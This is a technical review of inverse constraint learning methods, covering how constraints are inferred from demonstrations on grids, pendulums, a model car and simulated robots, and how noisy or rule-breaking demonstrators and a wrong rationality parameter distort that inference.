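### From lists of cells to a learned cost

A method that keeps a value for every candidate in every state can't handle continuous positions and speeds. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of constraints with a cost function, which a neural network can represent. The method keeps the known reward and the causal entropy, and alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy that earns a high reward at a low cost while keeping its choices varied. It then compares the policy's average features with the demonstrators', and raises the cost of features that appear more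 often in the policy's behaviour. A high-reward action that the demonstrators never take gradually acquires a high cost. The method needs a simulator to generate trajectories but not the transition probabilities.

Baert and colleagues' procedure learns a penalty, although they aim for hard constraints by allowing no difference between the average features. They prove that the procedure converges for small, finite problems and use an approximation for larger ones.

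Their first test was a grid in which the environment sometimes ignores the walker's action and moves the walker to a random neighbouring cell. The chance of this ranged from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points, according to a list of the experiments in Baert (2025), *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*. As the chance rose, the policy's reward fell slightly and its violations increased slightly. Two methods based on ordinary entropy did well when random moves were rare but got worse as such moves became common, as one would expect from the gamble.

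In an extended version published in *Machine Learning* in 2025, Baert and colleagues also tested the path-sampling method of Chou and colleagues. It always recovered the true constraints when moves were deterministic, but not reliably when they were random. A lucky demonstration may have a higher reward than the demonstrator could have expected, which leaves fewer higher-reward paths to learn from. Baert and colleagues reduced the constraint violations by also sampling paths with somewhat lower rewards, though this made the search larger.

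The causal method earned much higher reward and committed far fewer violations than its competitors on a highway driving task built from recordings of German traffic, where other drivers' behaviour is unpredictable. No method could eliminate violations, because some cars were already breaking the speed or distance limit at the start.

Causal entropy probably accounts for only part of this lead. The method also earned more reward with fewer violations than its competitors on three simulated robots with deterministic movements: a half-cheetah, a walker and an inverted pendulum. Maximising causal entropy is equivalent to maximising ordinary entropy there, so the advantage must have come from other differences between the methods, such as how they represent and train the cost. The grid isolates the effect of randomness better, since only the chance of a random move changes between settings. Baert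 and colleagues did not compare their method with that of McPherson and colleagues in either version, because they considered it unfair that the older method is given the transition probabilities. Their experiments therefore do not measure what is lost by replacing an explicit list of constraints with a learned cost on a grid small enough for both methods.

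## Continuous motion: pendulums and a model car (2021 to 2022)

The algorithms of Scobee and Sastry and of McPherson and colleagues store a table with an entry for every state, which is impossible for a swinging arm or a moving car. McPherson and colleagues named continuous states as the next step, and suggested that their recursion might then become a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the partial differential equation of optimal control. Kaylene Stocking, with McPherson and others, tried two more direct methods. One divides the continuous space into cells, and the other replaces the table with a neural network and random samples. Both assume deterministic transitions and use a fixed list of candidate constraints, whereas Anwar and colleagues learn a neural constraint function without such a list.

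### Cutting the space into cells

In the 2021 paper, Stocking and colleagues work mainly with a pendulum that has a motor at its pivot. Its state consists of an angle θ and an angular velocity, and the control is the motor's torque u. With gravity and length both set to 1, the angular acceleration is

θ″ = sin θ + u.

The pendulum stands upright at θ = 0 and hangs straight down at θ = π. The demonstrator has five seconds to reach a given goal state and tries to minimize squared torque without entering a forbidden region.

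The coarsest version of the model divides the angle into ten intervals of 36° (0.63 radians) and the velocity, from −6 to 6 radians per second, into ten intervals of 1.2. The resulting 100 cells are the states of an MDP, and nine torques between −2 and 2 are its actions.

A walker on a grid can step into any neighbouring cell, but a pendulum swinging fast in one direction can't move to the next cell in the other direction, whatever the torque. So for each cell and torque, the program simulates the pendulum from the cell's centre, applying the torque for a fixed time Δt, and takes the cell where the pendulum ends up as the next state.

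A fast pendulum may cross several cells during Δt, so checking only the first and last cells could let it jump over a forbidden region. The program therefore also records every candidate constraint that the simulated motion crosses on the way. It samples points along each recorded demonstration and records which candidate regions the demonstration enters, so the demonstrations do not need to be converted into cells and torques.

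Each transition ends by moving the pendulum to the centre of a cell, which introduces a rounding error. A shorter Δt produces more of these errors in five seconds, and the pendulum may even get stuck. For example, if Δt is 0.2 seconds and the pendulum starts at the centre of a cell with a velocity of 0.6, it turns through about 0.12 radians, but the edge of the cell is 0.31 radians away. It could also leave the cell by gaining another 0.6 in velocity, but only at the greatest acceleration that gravity and the motor can produce together. It therefore nearly always ends in the cell where it began, and the program puts it back at the centre. Stocking and colleagues found that the 100-cell model performed poorly at this setting for this reason.

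### Finding one forbidden region among a hundred

The candidate set for the pendulum was a 10-by-10 grid of regions, all equal in size to avoid favouring large ones. Stocking and colleagues tested two true constraints, each matching one candidate. One was next to the hanging position and the other was between 36° and 72° from upright. They drew 100 random pairs of start and goal states and removed those where the pendulum couldn't get from start to goal in five seconds, which left 65 demonstrations.

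A trajectory optimiser produced the demonstrations, using time steps of 0.01 seconds and stopping after ten iterations. The demonstrations did not come from the maximum entropy model, so in this respect the test was harder than Scobee and Sastry's grid experiment.

With a suitable Δt, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations in models with 100 to 1,600 cells. Using at least 400 cells made the results less sensitive to Δt, while the number of torques made little difference. Adding cells made the simulated motion more accurate up to about 900, but improved the inference little beyond 400. This is plausible because the inference depends only on which of the 100 regions a motion crosses, which a fairly crude simulation can often get right.

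Ranking in the top five narrows the search considerably, but an observer who accepts only the first candidate could still mark the wrong region as forbidden.

The second test used a pendulum whose length can change. Researchers use this model to study how people stand up from a chair, and Stocking and colleagues hoped that constraint inference could eventually locate the joint limits or painful positions behind a patient's lower back pain. The state consisted of angle, length and the velocity of each. Dividing angle and length into ten intervals each and both velocities into five each gave 2,500 states, and the model had 15 actions. Each of the 100 candidate constraints forbade one combination of angle and length at any velocity.

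Although the true constraint did not line up with the candidate regions, the two highest-ranked candidates closely matched it after five simulated demonstrations. The calculation took about five minutes on one processor core. The test involved no patients, and the equations left out the effect of changing length on rotation, so the test shows that the calculation is feasible but not that it could diagnose anyone.

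The number of cells limits this approach to systems with few dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, a four-dimensional system has 10,000 cells. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, an angle and a velocity for each joint, and would need 100 trillion cells.

### Counting samples instead of filling a table

The second method keeps the states continuous. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022) estimate the ratio Z(C)/Z₀ for each candidate C by counting. This ratio is one minus the eliminated mass, as on a grid, but with integrals in place of sums.

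Let 1_C(ξ) be 1 if trajectory ξ avoids C and 0 if it doesn't, and let p₀(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ))/Z₀ be the probability density of ξ under the nominal model. Then

Z(C)/Z₀ = (1/Z₀) ∫ exp(βR(ξ)) 1_C(ξ) dξ = ∫ p₀(ξ) 1_C(ξ) dξ = E[1_C(ξ)].

The right-hand side is the share of nominal trajectories that avoid C. If 3,000 of 10,000 sampled trajectories enter C, the estimated ratio is 0.7.

To generate the samples, Stocking and colleagues train a neural network to act as the policy. They want its trajectory distribution π(ξ) to match p₀(ξ), so they minimise the KL divergence

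E[log π(ξ) − log p₀(ξ)] = E[log π(ξ) − βR(ξ)] + log Z₀,

where the average is over trajectories from the network. Since log Z₀ is a constant, this is the same as maximising

E[R(ξ) − (1/β) log π(ξ)],

which is the expected reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise it without knowing Z₀.

Most programs for continuous controls draw each action from a bell curve, which has a single peak. If swinging left and swinging right are equally good, the policy should choose strong torques in both directions equally often, but a bell curve must either favor one direction or put most of its probability on weak torques in between. Stocking and colleagues therefore keep the states continuous but allow only a few fixed control values, and the network gives each value its own probability.

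Training and sampling don't use the demonstrations, so here too an observer who knows the task can prepare the ranking in advance. If transitions are deterministic, the observer could also find further constraints without more training, by discarding the samples that enter the first constraint. The remaining samples are samples from the constrained model, and the share of them that enters each remaining candidate constraint gives the next ranking. But a first constraint that eliminates 92% of the probability mass leaves only about 800 of 10,000 samples.

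### How many samples are enough

Each sample either avoids C or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the estimated share. With n samples, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For 10,000 samples and an error of 0.02, this bound is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. Across all 100 candidates, the same bound applies to the chance that any estimate is off by more than about 0.025.

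A small error in the estimated eliminated mass can still cause a large error in the likelihood. Suppose one candidate constraint has an eliminated mass of 0.99 and another 0.999. The difference of 0.009 is less than the error Hoeffding's inequality allows, yet the second constraint makes each demonstration ten times as probable as the first does. The comparison is therefore least reliable among the candidates that increase the likelihood most.

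Hoeffding's inequality also bounds only the sampling error, not the error from an imperfect policy. A network that has found one of two equally good routes has a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69, from the right distribution, so training may stop there. Every candidate on the other route would then have an estimated share of zero, however many samples the program drew. Weighting each sample by exp(βR(ξ))/π(ξ) would partly fix this, though the paper doesn't do it. The program can compute π(ξ), the probability that the network gives each trajectory. The weights correct the balance between routes as long as the network takes each route at least occasionally.

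Near-optimal demonstrators create a different difficulty, because at a high β almost every sample follows the best path and few show what a demonstrator would do if that path were closed. For example, the commuter can cross the river by tunnel, bridge or ferry, with rewards of −1, −2 and −3. At β = 10, an unconstrained commuter avoids the tunnel on about one trip in 22,000. A set of 10,000 samples has a 64% chance of containing no such trip, and the estimate of Z(C)/Z₀ for a ban on the tunnel is then zero.

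Stocking and colleagues propose sampling at a lower value, β_s, and correcting the result to the demonstrator's value, β_d. They express the correction as a product of two averages, which combine into one:

Z_d(C)/Z_s = E[1_C(ξ) exp((β_d − β_s) R(ξ))].

Here Z_d(C) is the demonstrator's partition function under the constraint, Z_s is the unconstrained one at β_s, and the average is over unconstrained samples at β_s. The proof is the same as the previous one once exp(β_d R) is written as the product of exp(β_s R) and the correction. Z_s is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the smallest average is the most likely. For the single river, sampling at β = 1 solves the problem, because about a third of the samples then avoid the tunnel.

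Reweighting becomes harder as trajectories get longer. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is, under fairly general conditions, roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. Suppose a trip crosses 20 such rivers, the commuter has β = 10, and the first tunnel is closed. Nearly every trip then uses the first bridge and the other 19 tunnels, and the rule gives:

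| β used for sampling | Approximate number of samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,400 |
| 3 | 56 |
| 10 | 22,000 |

At β = 10 the samples almost never take the first bridge, while at β = 1 they take too many unnecessary bridges and ferries later. A sensible β lies between these values, but the paper gives no rule for choosing it. Its two experiments rank candidates by their plain shares.

### The pendulum again, and a car on a track

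Stocking and colleagues compared the two methods on the two-dimensional pendulum, with the same two true constraints and 100 candidates. They trained a separate policy for each of the 65 goals and drew 10,000 samples for each demonstration. They ran the cell-based method at its best settings. On average over 200 random selections of demonstrations, both methods ranked the constraint near the hanging position about equally well, and the sampling method did better on the one nearer to upright.

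The difference arises because, close to upright, a small error in the angle grows almost threefold every second unless the motor corrects it. Rounding to the centre of a cell can therefore put the simulated pendulum on a quite different path. Near the hanging position, the same error oscillates without growing.

The scoring method may have made the inference less accurate. The demonstrations had different starts and goals, and Stocking and colleagues ranked each candidate constraint by Φ, the share of probability mass it eliminates, averaged across these tasks. The likelihood instead multiplies the factors 1/(1 − Φ) for each task. Suppose one candidate has shares of 0.99 and 0 in two tasks, while another has 0.5 in both. The second has a slightly higher average, but the first makes the pair of demonstrations 100 times as probable and the second only four times. The two methods give nearly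 the same ranking when all the shares are small.

In the second experiment, a person steered a one-tenth-scale car by radio along an 8.5-metre track, trying to stay in the right-hand lane and finish quickly. An obstacle region blocked that lane between 6.7 and 7.4 metres. Stocking and colleagues modelled the car with four state variables (two for position, plus heading and speed) and nine possible controls. The reward penalised distance from the centre of the lane 2,000 times as heavily as distance from the finish. They chose these weights, and β, to match how the person drove when not avoiding an obstacle.

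The 28 candidates were equal stretches of road, 14 in each lane. The program drew 1,000 trajectories and discarded those that left the track or didn't finish. It then analysed each of seven recorded drives separately. It chose the region that best matched the obstacle in three drives and a neighbouring region in the other four, because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary in those four.

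Analysing the seven drives together would probably have worked better. The ranking was fixed before the drives, so the neighbour must have ranked above the matching region, and the program can have chosen the matching region only on drives where the car crossed the neighbour. Combining the drives would therefore have ruled out the neighbour and left the matching region ranked first, as long as the car had not entered any part of the matching region.

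The result is encouraging given that a real person drove the car, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimated probabilities are. An unobstructed driver with this reward would cross almost every region in the right-hand lane, so nearly any method that looked for the region missing from the demonstrations would have found it. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality also allows errors of about 0.06 at the 0.001 level, so the order of two neighbouring regions with shares close to 1 could easily have been due to chance.

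Choosing constraints from a fixed list makes the result easy to interpret, but it can be no more precise than the regions on the list. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by solving directly for the centre of a circular obstacle of known radius. It uses the difference between the action a robot had planned and the one its safety system substituted, so the observer has to know both. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs neither a list nor known dynamics, and learns a constraint represented by a neural network from safe demonstrations alone.

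### How confident to be in the winner

One candidate constraint usually ranks first even when nothing is forbidden. In the 2021 paper, Stocking and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the top-ranked candidate is a real constraint, assuming that either it is the only constraint or there are none.

Let p be the prior probability that the constraint is real, and let Φ be its eliminated mass. If it is real, all N demonstrations avoid the region with certainty. If it isn't, each avoids the region by chance with probability 1 − Φ, and all N do so with probability (1 − Φ)^N. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the constraint is real is

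p / [p + (1 − Φ)^N (1 − p)].

The paper has a minus sign where the formula needs a plus. With Φ = 0.3, nine demonstrations and a prior of 0.5, the printed formula gives an impossible probability of 1.04, while the correct one gives 0.96.

With a prior of 0.01, the same nine demonstrations give a probability of only 0.20 that the constraint is real. If there are 100 candidate regions, each with a share of 0.3, and exactly one is forbidden, nine demonstrations will avoid any given harmless region by chance 4% of the time. They will therefore avoid about four of the 99 harmless regions as well as the forbidden one. Reaching 95% confidence from a prior of 0.01 takes 22 demonstrations.

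The prior therefore has to be the probability that a particular region is forbidden, not the probability that any region is. An observer who thinks there is an even chance that one of 100 regions is forbidden, and has no idea which, should give each region a prior of 0.005.

Stocking and colleagues say that calculating the probabilities of all possible constraints quickly becomes intractable. That is true when constraints can be combined, but if at most one candidate is real, the calculation is a single sum over the list. The weight for no constraint is its prior, and the weight for each candidate that the demonstrations avoid is its prior divided by (1 − Φ)^N. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. Suppose nine demonstrations cross 98 of the 100 regions and avoid two neighbours, each with Φ = 0.3. If the prior probability of a constraint is 50%, split equally among the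 regions, each neighbour has a 17% chance of being forbidden, and the chance that neither is forbidden is 67%.

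## How noisy, mistaken or rule-breaking demonstrators mislead the inference

The confidence formula of Stocking and colleagues assumes that demonstrators never enter a forbidden region and that they avoid a harmless one only by chance, at the rate the nominal model predicts. But real people break rules, and they also avoid harmless regions for reasons the model leaves out.

Maximum-likelihood constraint inference can tolerate demonstrators who earn less reward than they could, but it cannot learn a constraint that any of the demonstrations violates. Stocking and colleagues call the framework "well-suited to noisy or sub-optimal demonstrators", while Scobee and Sastry write that "all provided demonstrations must perfectly respect a constraint" before the method can learn it.

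### Wasted reward and broken rules

Under a constraint C, a demonstration ξ has probability exp(βR(ξ))/Z(C) if C permits it and zero otherwise. Noise that only lowers the reward R(ξ) leaves this probability positive, but any breach of C makes it zero.

A demonstrator who sometimes chooses a lower-reward option does little harm to the inference. Suppose the tunnel is closed and the commuter crosses by bridge four times and by ferry once, although the bridge was available and better. At β = 1, the ferry trip is 0.37 times as probable as another bridge trip. But that factor is the same under every constraint that permits the ferry, so it cancels when the observer compares those constraints. The five trips are still 238 times as probable under a ban on the tunnel as under no ban. The ferry trip even helps, because it shows that the ferry is open.

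The deductive method of Chou and colleagues can't handle the same five trips, because it would conclude from the ferry trip that both better routes are forbidden, while the other four trips show that the bridge is open. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, lists learning from suboptimal demonstrations among the advantages of its method over earlier ones. This is an advantage over the deductive method, but the likelihood method already tolerated random losses of reward.

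In their survey, Liu and colleagues call the underlying assumption bounded rationality. It holds that a demonstrator takes every permitted action, however poor, with some probability but never takes a forbidden one. This combination is odd because it implies, for example, that a driver who often misses the exit never crosses a solid line.

### One breach in a hundred trips

Suppose demonstrators obey a rule on 99% of trips. The chance that 100 recordings all obey the rule is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the true constraint has a likelihood of zero, however well it explains the remaining recordings.

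More recordings make this worse, although they are also the main protection against false positives. Take a harmless candidate whose share is right at Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold of 0.1:

| Recordings | Chance that all of them avoid the harmless candidate | Chance that at least one breaks the true constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 10% |
| 25 | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 63% |

The sum of the two risks is lowest at about 25 recordings, where it is still 30%.

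If a demonstrator breaks the true constraint, the algorithm may choose a less restrictive one. In the six-cell grid, suppose gravel is forbidden, and the observer has 99 recordings of the direct walk, S-M-G, and one of S-A-S-M-G, in which the walker steps onto the gravel at A and straight back. That one walk rules out bans on gravel, A, stepping up and stepping down, leaving only bans on B and C as candidates. The algorithm bans B, then stops because no remaining walk reaches C. An agent that learned from these recordings would avoid B but walk on A.

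In an earlier example, B was the only forbidden cell, and the same recording of S-A-S-M-G kept the algorithm from wrongly banning gravel. A hundred recordings can nearly establish whether the walker was allowed on A, though a single one can't. If A were open and only B forbidden, the walker would take this detour 12% of the time, and the probability of taking it at most once in a hundred walks would be about 1 in 22,000. The algorithm doesn't use this evidence, because it gives a candidate a likelihood of zero whether the recordings violate it once or fifty times.

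Sometimes no weaker constraint is available. If M is forbidden, and the observer has 99 recordings of the long way round and one of S-M-G, the recordings together violate every minimal constraint in the grid. The algorithm then returns no constraints, even though the nominal model gives 99 long walks out of 100 a probability far below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

When a rule limits a quantity such as speed or risk, the most extreme demonstration determines the inferred limit. Suppose the candidates include a separate ban on each speed above 100 km/h. A driver who once accelerates to 130 passes through all the speeds in between and rules out the bans on them, so the inferred limit can be no lower than 130. McPherson and colleagues' chance constraints have the same weakness, since the estimated threshold is the largest risk that any demonstrator accepted. If 99 walkers take the boardwalk past the pond and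 one takes the bank, the estimate rises from 10% to 30%, and none of the three paths is forbidden any longer.

The likelihood also doesn't depend on the size of a breach, so a wheel one centimetre over the line counts as much as a drive through the obstacle. Measurement error can even make a breach appear where none happened. If a trip produces 100 position readings close to a boundary, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the wrong side, then about 1% of trips that obey the rule will appear to break it.

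### A wrong value of β

An observer has to assume some value for β, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on it. Take the five bridge crossings again, with a prior probability of 1% that the tunnel is closed:

| Assumed β | Likelihood gain from forbidding the tunnel | Probability that the tunnel is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 238 | 71% |
| 2 | 24,000 | 99.6% |

The five recordings are the same in every row. Suppose the tunnel is open and the commuter hardly cares about the route, with a true β of 0.1. The commuter would then avoid the tunnel five times in a row 10% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 2 would treat those five trips as 24,000-to-1 evidence that the tunnel is closed.

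*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a similar result for inferring rewards. Once a person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person is a perfect optimiser, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β. A low β is therefore the safer guess, because it prevents overconfidence when the person is careless and does little harm otherwise.

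Too high a β can produce false bans on good options that people neglected. Too low a β can also produce false bans, but on poor options that nobody wanted, because the observer expects people to choose those options often and treats their absence as evidence of a ban. Suppose the tunnel is closed, the ferry is open, and the commuter's true β is 2. There is an 8% chance that the commuter takes the bridge on twenty trips in a row. With the tunnel already forbidden, forbidding the ferry as well makes those trips 13 times as probable at the correct β, but about 400,000 times as probable at β = 0.1.

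Estimating β from the demonstrations is harder than it looks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that β cannot be identified without a calibration reward, a known reward against which to measure a person's choices. Constraint inference starts from a known reward, but an unknown constraint can distort the estimate just as badly. With nothing forbidden, the probability of a bridge crossing is

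1 / (e^β + 1 + e^(−β)),

which is largest at β = 0. An observer who fits β to the five crossings before looking for constraints would therefore conclude that the commuter chooses at random. At β = 0 the bans on the tunnel and the ferry are equally likely, so the evidence that pointed to the tunnel has gone.

The estimate should therefore come from behaviour that the unknown constraint didn't affect, as it did for the model car, where Stocking and colleagues used β = 200. For the pendulum, they chose 0.67 because it fitted the demonstrations best, which risks absorbing some of the constraint's effect into β. (The two values aren't comparable, because β depends on the scale of the reward.)

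### Habits and unknown shortcuts

A careless commuter will eventually take an open tunnel, and that one trip shows that it isn't banned, but a commuter who has never heard of the tunnel will never take it. The next table lists several reasons for avoiding the tunnel. In every row, the observer assumes β = 1 and the usual rewards, and so calculates that ten trips without the tunnel are 57,000 times as probable with a ban as without one.

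| Why the commuter avoids the tunnel | Chance that 10 trips all avoid it | Chance that 100 trips all avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The tunnel is closed | 100% | 100% |
| The commuter doesn't know about it | 100% | 100% |
| Its true reward is −6, not −1 | 88% | 26% |
| Its true reward is −3, not −1 | 9% | Almost zero |
| The commuter's true β is 0.1 | 1% | Almost zero |
| Chance alone, with the model correct | 1 in 57,000 | Almost zero |

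More data corrects the errors in the lower rows but strengthens the error in the second row, because each further trip by the ignorant commuter triples the evidence for a closure that doesn't exist.

An observer who allowed for ignorance would be much less confident that the tunnel is closed. Suppose the prior probability of a closure is 1%, and there is a 5% chance that the commuter doesn't know about an open tunnel. The recordings are equally likely under ignorance and closure, so the probability of closure stays below 17% however many trips are recorded. The standard calculation, which leaves out ignorance, puts it at 99.8% after ten trips.

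Recording more people helps more than recording more trips by the same people. If only 5% of commuters know about the tunnel, one commuter will most likely never use it in a hundred trips. If a hundred different commuters make one trip each, and those who know the tunnel take it two-thirds of the time, the chance that nobody uses it is only 3%. The likelihood formula treats the two data sets alike because it assumes all demonstrations are independent.

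A demonstrator who is always cautious misleads the inference in the same way as an ignorant one. Caution probably explains why Stocking and colleagues' program chose a region next to the obstacle when their driver turned early. In Scobee and Sastry's walking test, a shared habit of passing on one side may explain the cells wrongly inferred to be constraints.

*Human irrationality* (2021) measured how much harm this kind of mistake does when the unknown is the reward. It simulated people with several systematic irrationalities and compared an observer who knew the type of irrationality with one who always assumed random noise at β = 10. The loss from assuming the wrong type was much greater than the differences between the types when the observer knew them. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid, because a larger one at the top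 is more than four steps away. The observer who assumes random noise concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. An observer who already knew both rewards, as in constraint inference, would conclude that something blocks the way to the top.

Adjusting a single β can't fix this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that when a reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of AI outputs, a fixed β describes only how noisy those choices are overall, so the model may learn the effects of a bias as if they were preferences.

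### A wrong nominal reward

More data may or may not correct an observer's mistake about the reward. With a true reward of −3, the commuter takes the tunnel on about one trip in five, so the observer rarely infers a false ban for long. With a true reward of −6, the first tunnel trip comes after about 76 trips on average. Until then, the evidence for the ban grows exactly as it would if the tunnel were closed.

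A single tunnel trip makes the observer overcorrect. It reduces the likelihood of the ban to zero, so the observer returns to a model in which the commuter takes the tunnel on two-thirds of trips, although the true rate is one in 76. The method cannot represent reluctance because it can only forbid the tunnel or leave the assumed reward unchanged.

A wrong reward can also hide a real constraint. Suppose the tunnel is closed and the observer wrongly believes that the tunnel's reward is −3. Avoiding the tunnel would then seem natural even if it were open, so five bridge crossings make the closure only 3.3 times as probable, compared with 238 times under the correct reward.

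Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an error in the scale of the rewards is equivalent to an error in β and changes how strong the evidence for a constraint is. If the relative sizes of the rewards are wrong, the error also changes which option's absence the observer treats as evidence of a constraint, and no choice of β can correct that.

### Testing neural methods on broken rules

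Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of these effects in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compared four methods that replace the list of candidate constraints with a neural network. Maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL) descends from Scobee and Sastry's algorithm through the work of Anwar and colleagues. Two others, BC2L and GACL, train a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour. BC2L uses the classifier's output as a constraint, while GACL adds it to the reward as a penalty. The fourth, VICRL, learns a probability distribution over constraints.

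The main tests used five simulated robots, each with a limit on how far it could move in one direction. The rewards encouraged crossing this limit. Because nobody knows the true constraints of real people, Liu and colleagues trained agents that were given the limit and used recordings of their behavior as demonstrations. They then measured how often a policy learned from the recordings crossed the limit, and how much reward it earned before doing so.

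The learned policies often crossed the limit even when every demonstration was clean:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| BC2L | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% |
| MECL | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% |
| VICRL | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% |

Liu and colleagues made the demonstrators take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded trajectories broke the limit. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the learned policies violated the limit more often and earned less permitted reward as this share rose. Performance fell most for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

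A method based on a list of bans would have had trouble much earlier. When 20% of trajectories break the rules, ten recordings have only an 11% chance of containing no violations. If the candidates were bans on separate stretches of the track, the algorithm would rule out the ban on each stretch that any robot had entered.

MECL avoids this because it has no absolute veto. Its network gives each state-action pair a feasibility φ between 0 and 1, and a trajectory's feasibility is the product of the values along it. Suppose the demonstrators visit a pair n_D times per trajectory on average, and the learner's current policy visits it n_π times. For N demonstrations, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to log φ at that pair is

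N (n_D − n_π).

Training lowers the feasibility wherever the policy goes more often than the demonstrators did. If the demonstrators enter a forbidden zone on 1% of trips and the policy enters it on 60%, the zone's feasibility still falls. If the demonstrators enter it on 80% of trips, there may be no difference to learn from. This is consistent with MECL holding up at moderate violation rates and doing worse at the highest one.

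Multiplying the feasibilities of individual steps to score a whole trajectory causes problems on long tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that a single unfamiliar step can make the whole trajectory count as unsafe, which leads to overcautious behaviour. Many slightly doubtful steps can have the same effect. The half-cheetah's task lasts 1,000 steps, and if every step had a feasibility of 0.99, the whole run would have a feasibility of about 0.00004.

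The test of rule-breaking has two limitations. Random actions reduce reward as well as break rules, so the results don't show how much each effect harmed the inference. The demonstrators were also trained agents with random errors added, so the test can't measure the effect of human habits, which don't resemble random noise.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements at levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods generally worked until the noise reached about 0.1. Moderate noise sometimes reduced violations for MECL and BC2L because it made the learned constraints stricter, so a lower violation rate doesn't always mean that the learned constraint is more accurate.

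The benchmark's 7-by-7 grids show this more directly. They tested exact recovery of the constraints, rather than breaches, on four layouts of forbidden cells. BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that matched the demonstrator's well, but the constraints they recovered differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. The penalty that MECL and VICRL place on large constraints during training had only a limited effect.

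The violation rates are weak evidence about Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, since they depend on how well a network trains and how well a policy learns to obey it. The oversized constraints are more relevant, because both kinds of method raise the likelihood of the demonstrations by forbidding whatever the demonstrators don't do. A list of hard bans lacks the neural methods' tolerance of occasional breaches.

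### More recent measurements

Liu and colleagues report in their survey that methods which learn from a fixed data set, without further trials in the environment, are strongly affected by its proportions of expert trajectories, trajectories that break the constraint, and trajectories that obey it but earn little reward. Counting the last two groups separately would show which kind of noise harms the inference, which the benchmark's random actions could not show.

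*How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) studied robots that copy demonstrations directly, without inferring a constraint. The robot had to move an object while keeping to a fixed geometric relation. The study varied the number of demonstrations and tested four levels of violation size. A likelihood with hard constraints can't use these differences in size, because it treats every violation as equally serious.

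*TraCeS* (2025) learned constraints from trajectories labelled acceptable or unacceptable. With 1,000 trajectories and up to 20% of the labels wrong, the learned policy's cost stayed near or below the permitted level at all but the highest error rates. As the labels got worse, the policy became more cautious and earned less reward. An estimator that weighs all the labels together can thus tolerate dozens of errors, whereas a single bad demonstration can eliminate a true constraint from Scobee and Sastry's list. The comparison is inexact because wrong labels are not the same as rule-breaking demonstrators.

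## Methods that allow for violations and doubt (2021 to 2026)

Scobee and Sastry left to future work the problem of learning constraints that demonstrators generally respect, without first discarding the demonstrations that violate them. Most later methods attempt this by assigning a finite penalty to violations. Some also infer a probability for each possible set of constraints instead of choosing a single set.

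### Penalties in place of bans

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, dropped the assumption that demonstrators never break a constraint. Their method learns a penalty for each state, action and feature and subtracts it from the nominal reward. If w_N holds the nominal weights on the features φ, and w_P the penalties, the reward for a step is

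R(s, a, s′) = (w_N − w_P)·φ(s, a, s′).

This is maximum entropy IRL with the nominal weights held fixed. Training raises the penalty on a state when the model enters it more often than the demonstrators did, and lowers the penalty when less often.

Suppose a commuter makes 100 trips across the river and takes the tunnel once. Because of that one trip, Scobee and Sastry's method rules out a ban on the tunnel. A penalty only has to lower the model's share of tunnel trips to 1%. At β = 1, a penalty of about 5.3 does this, and it makes the recorded trips more than 10⁴⁴ times as probable as they are without the penalty.

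If no trip uses the tunnel, the model always predicts more tunnel trips than the recordings contain, so the tunnel's penalty keeps rising, ever more slowly, and approaches a ban. The same happens to the ferry if every trip goes by bridge. The method therefore still tends to forbid any option the demonstrators never used, and the size of such a penalty depends on when training stops. Glazier and colleagues describe their method as biased towards a minimal set of constraints, but the likelihood they maximise has no term for the number of penalties.

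To compare their method with the greedy algorithm, they had to turn penalties back into bans. They convert a penalty r into a "probability" of being a constraint with

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − σ)/σ)),

where σ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards in the nominal and learned models. A penalty of σ gives a ζ of 0.5, and a ζ of 0.6 takes a penalty of about 1.4σ. This is a rescaled penalty and not a probability in the sense of Bayes' rule. A feature with no penalty at all gets a ζ of 0.27, whether the observer has ten recordings or ten thousand.

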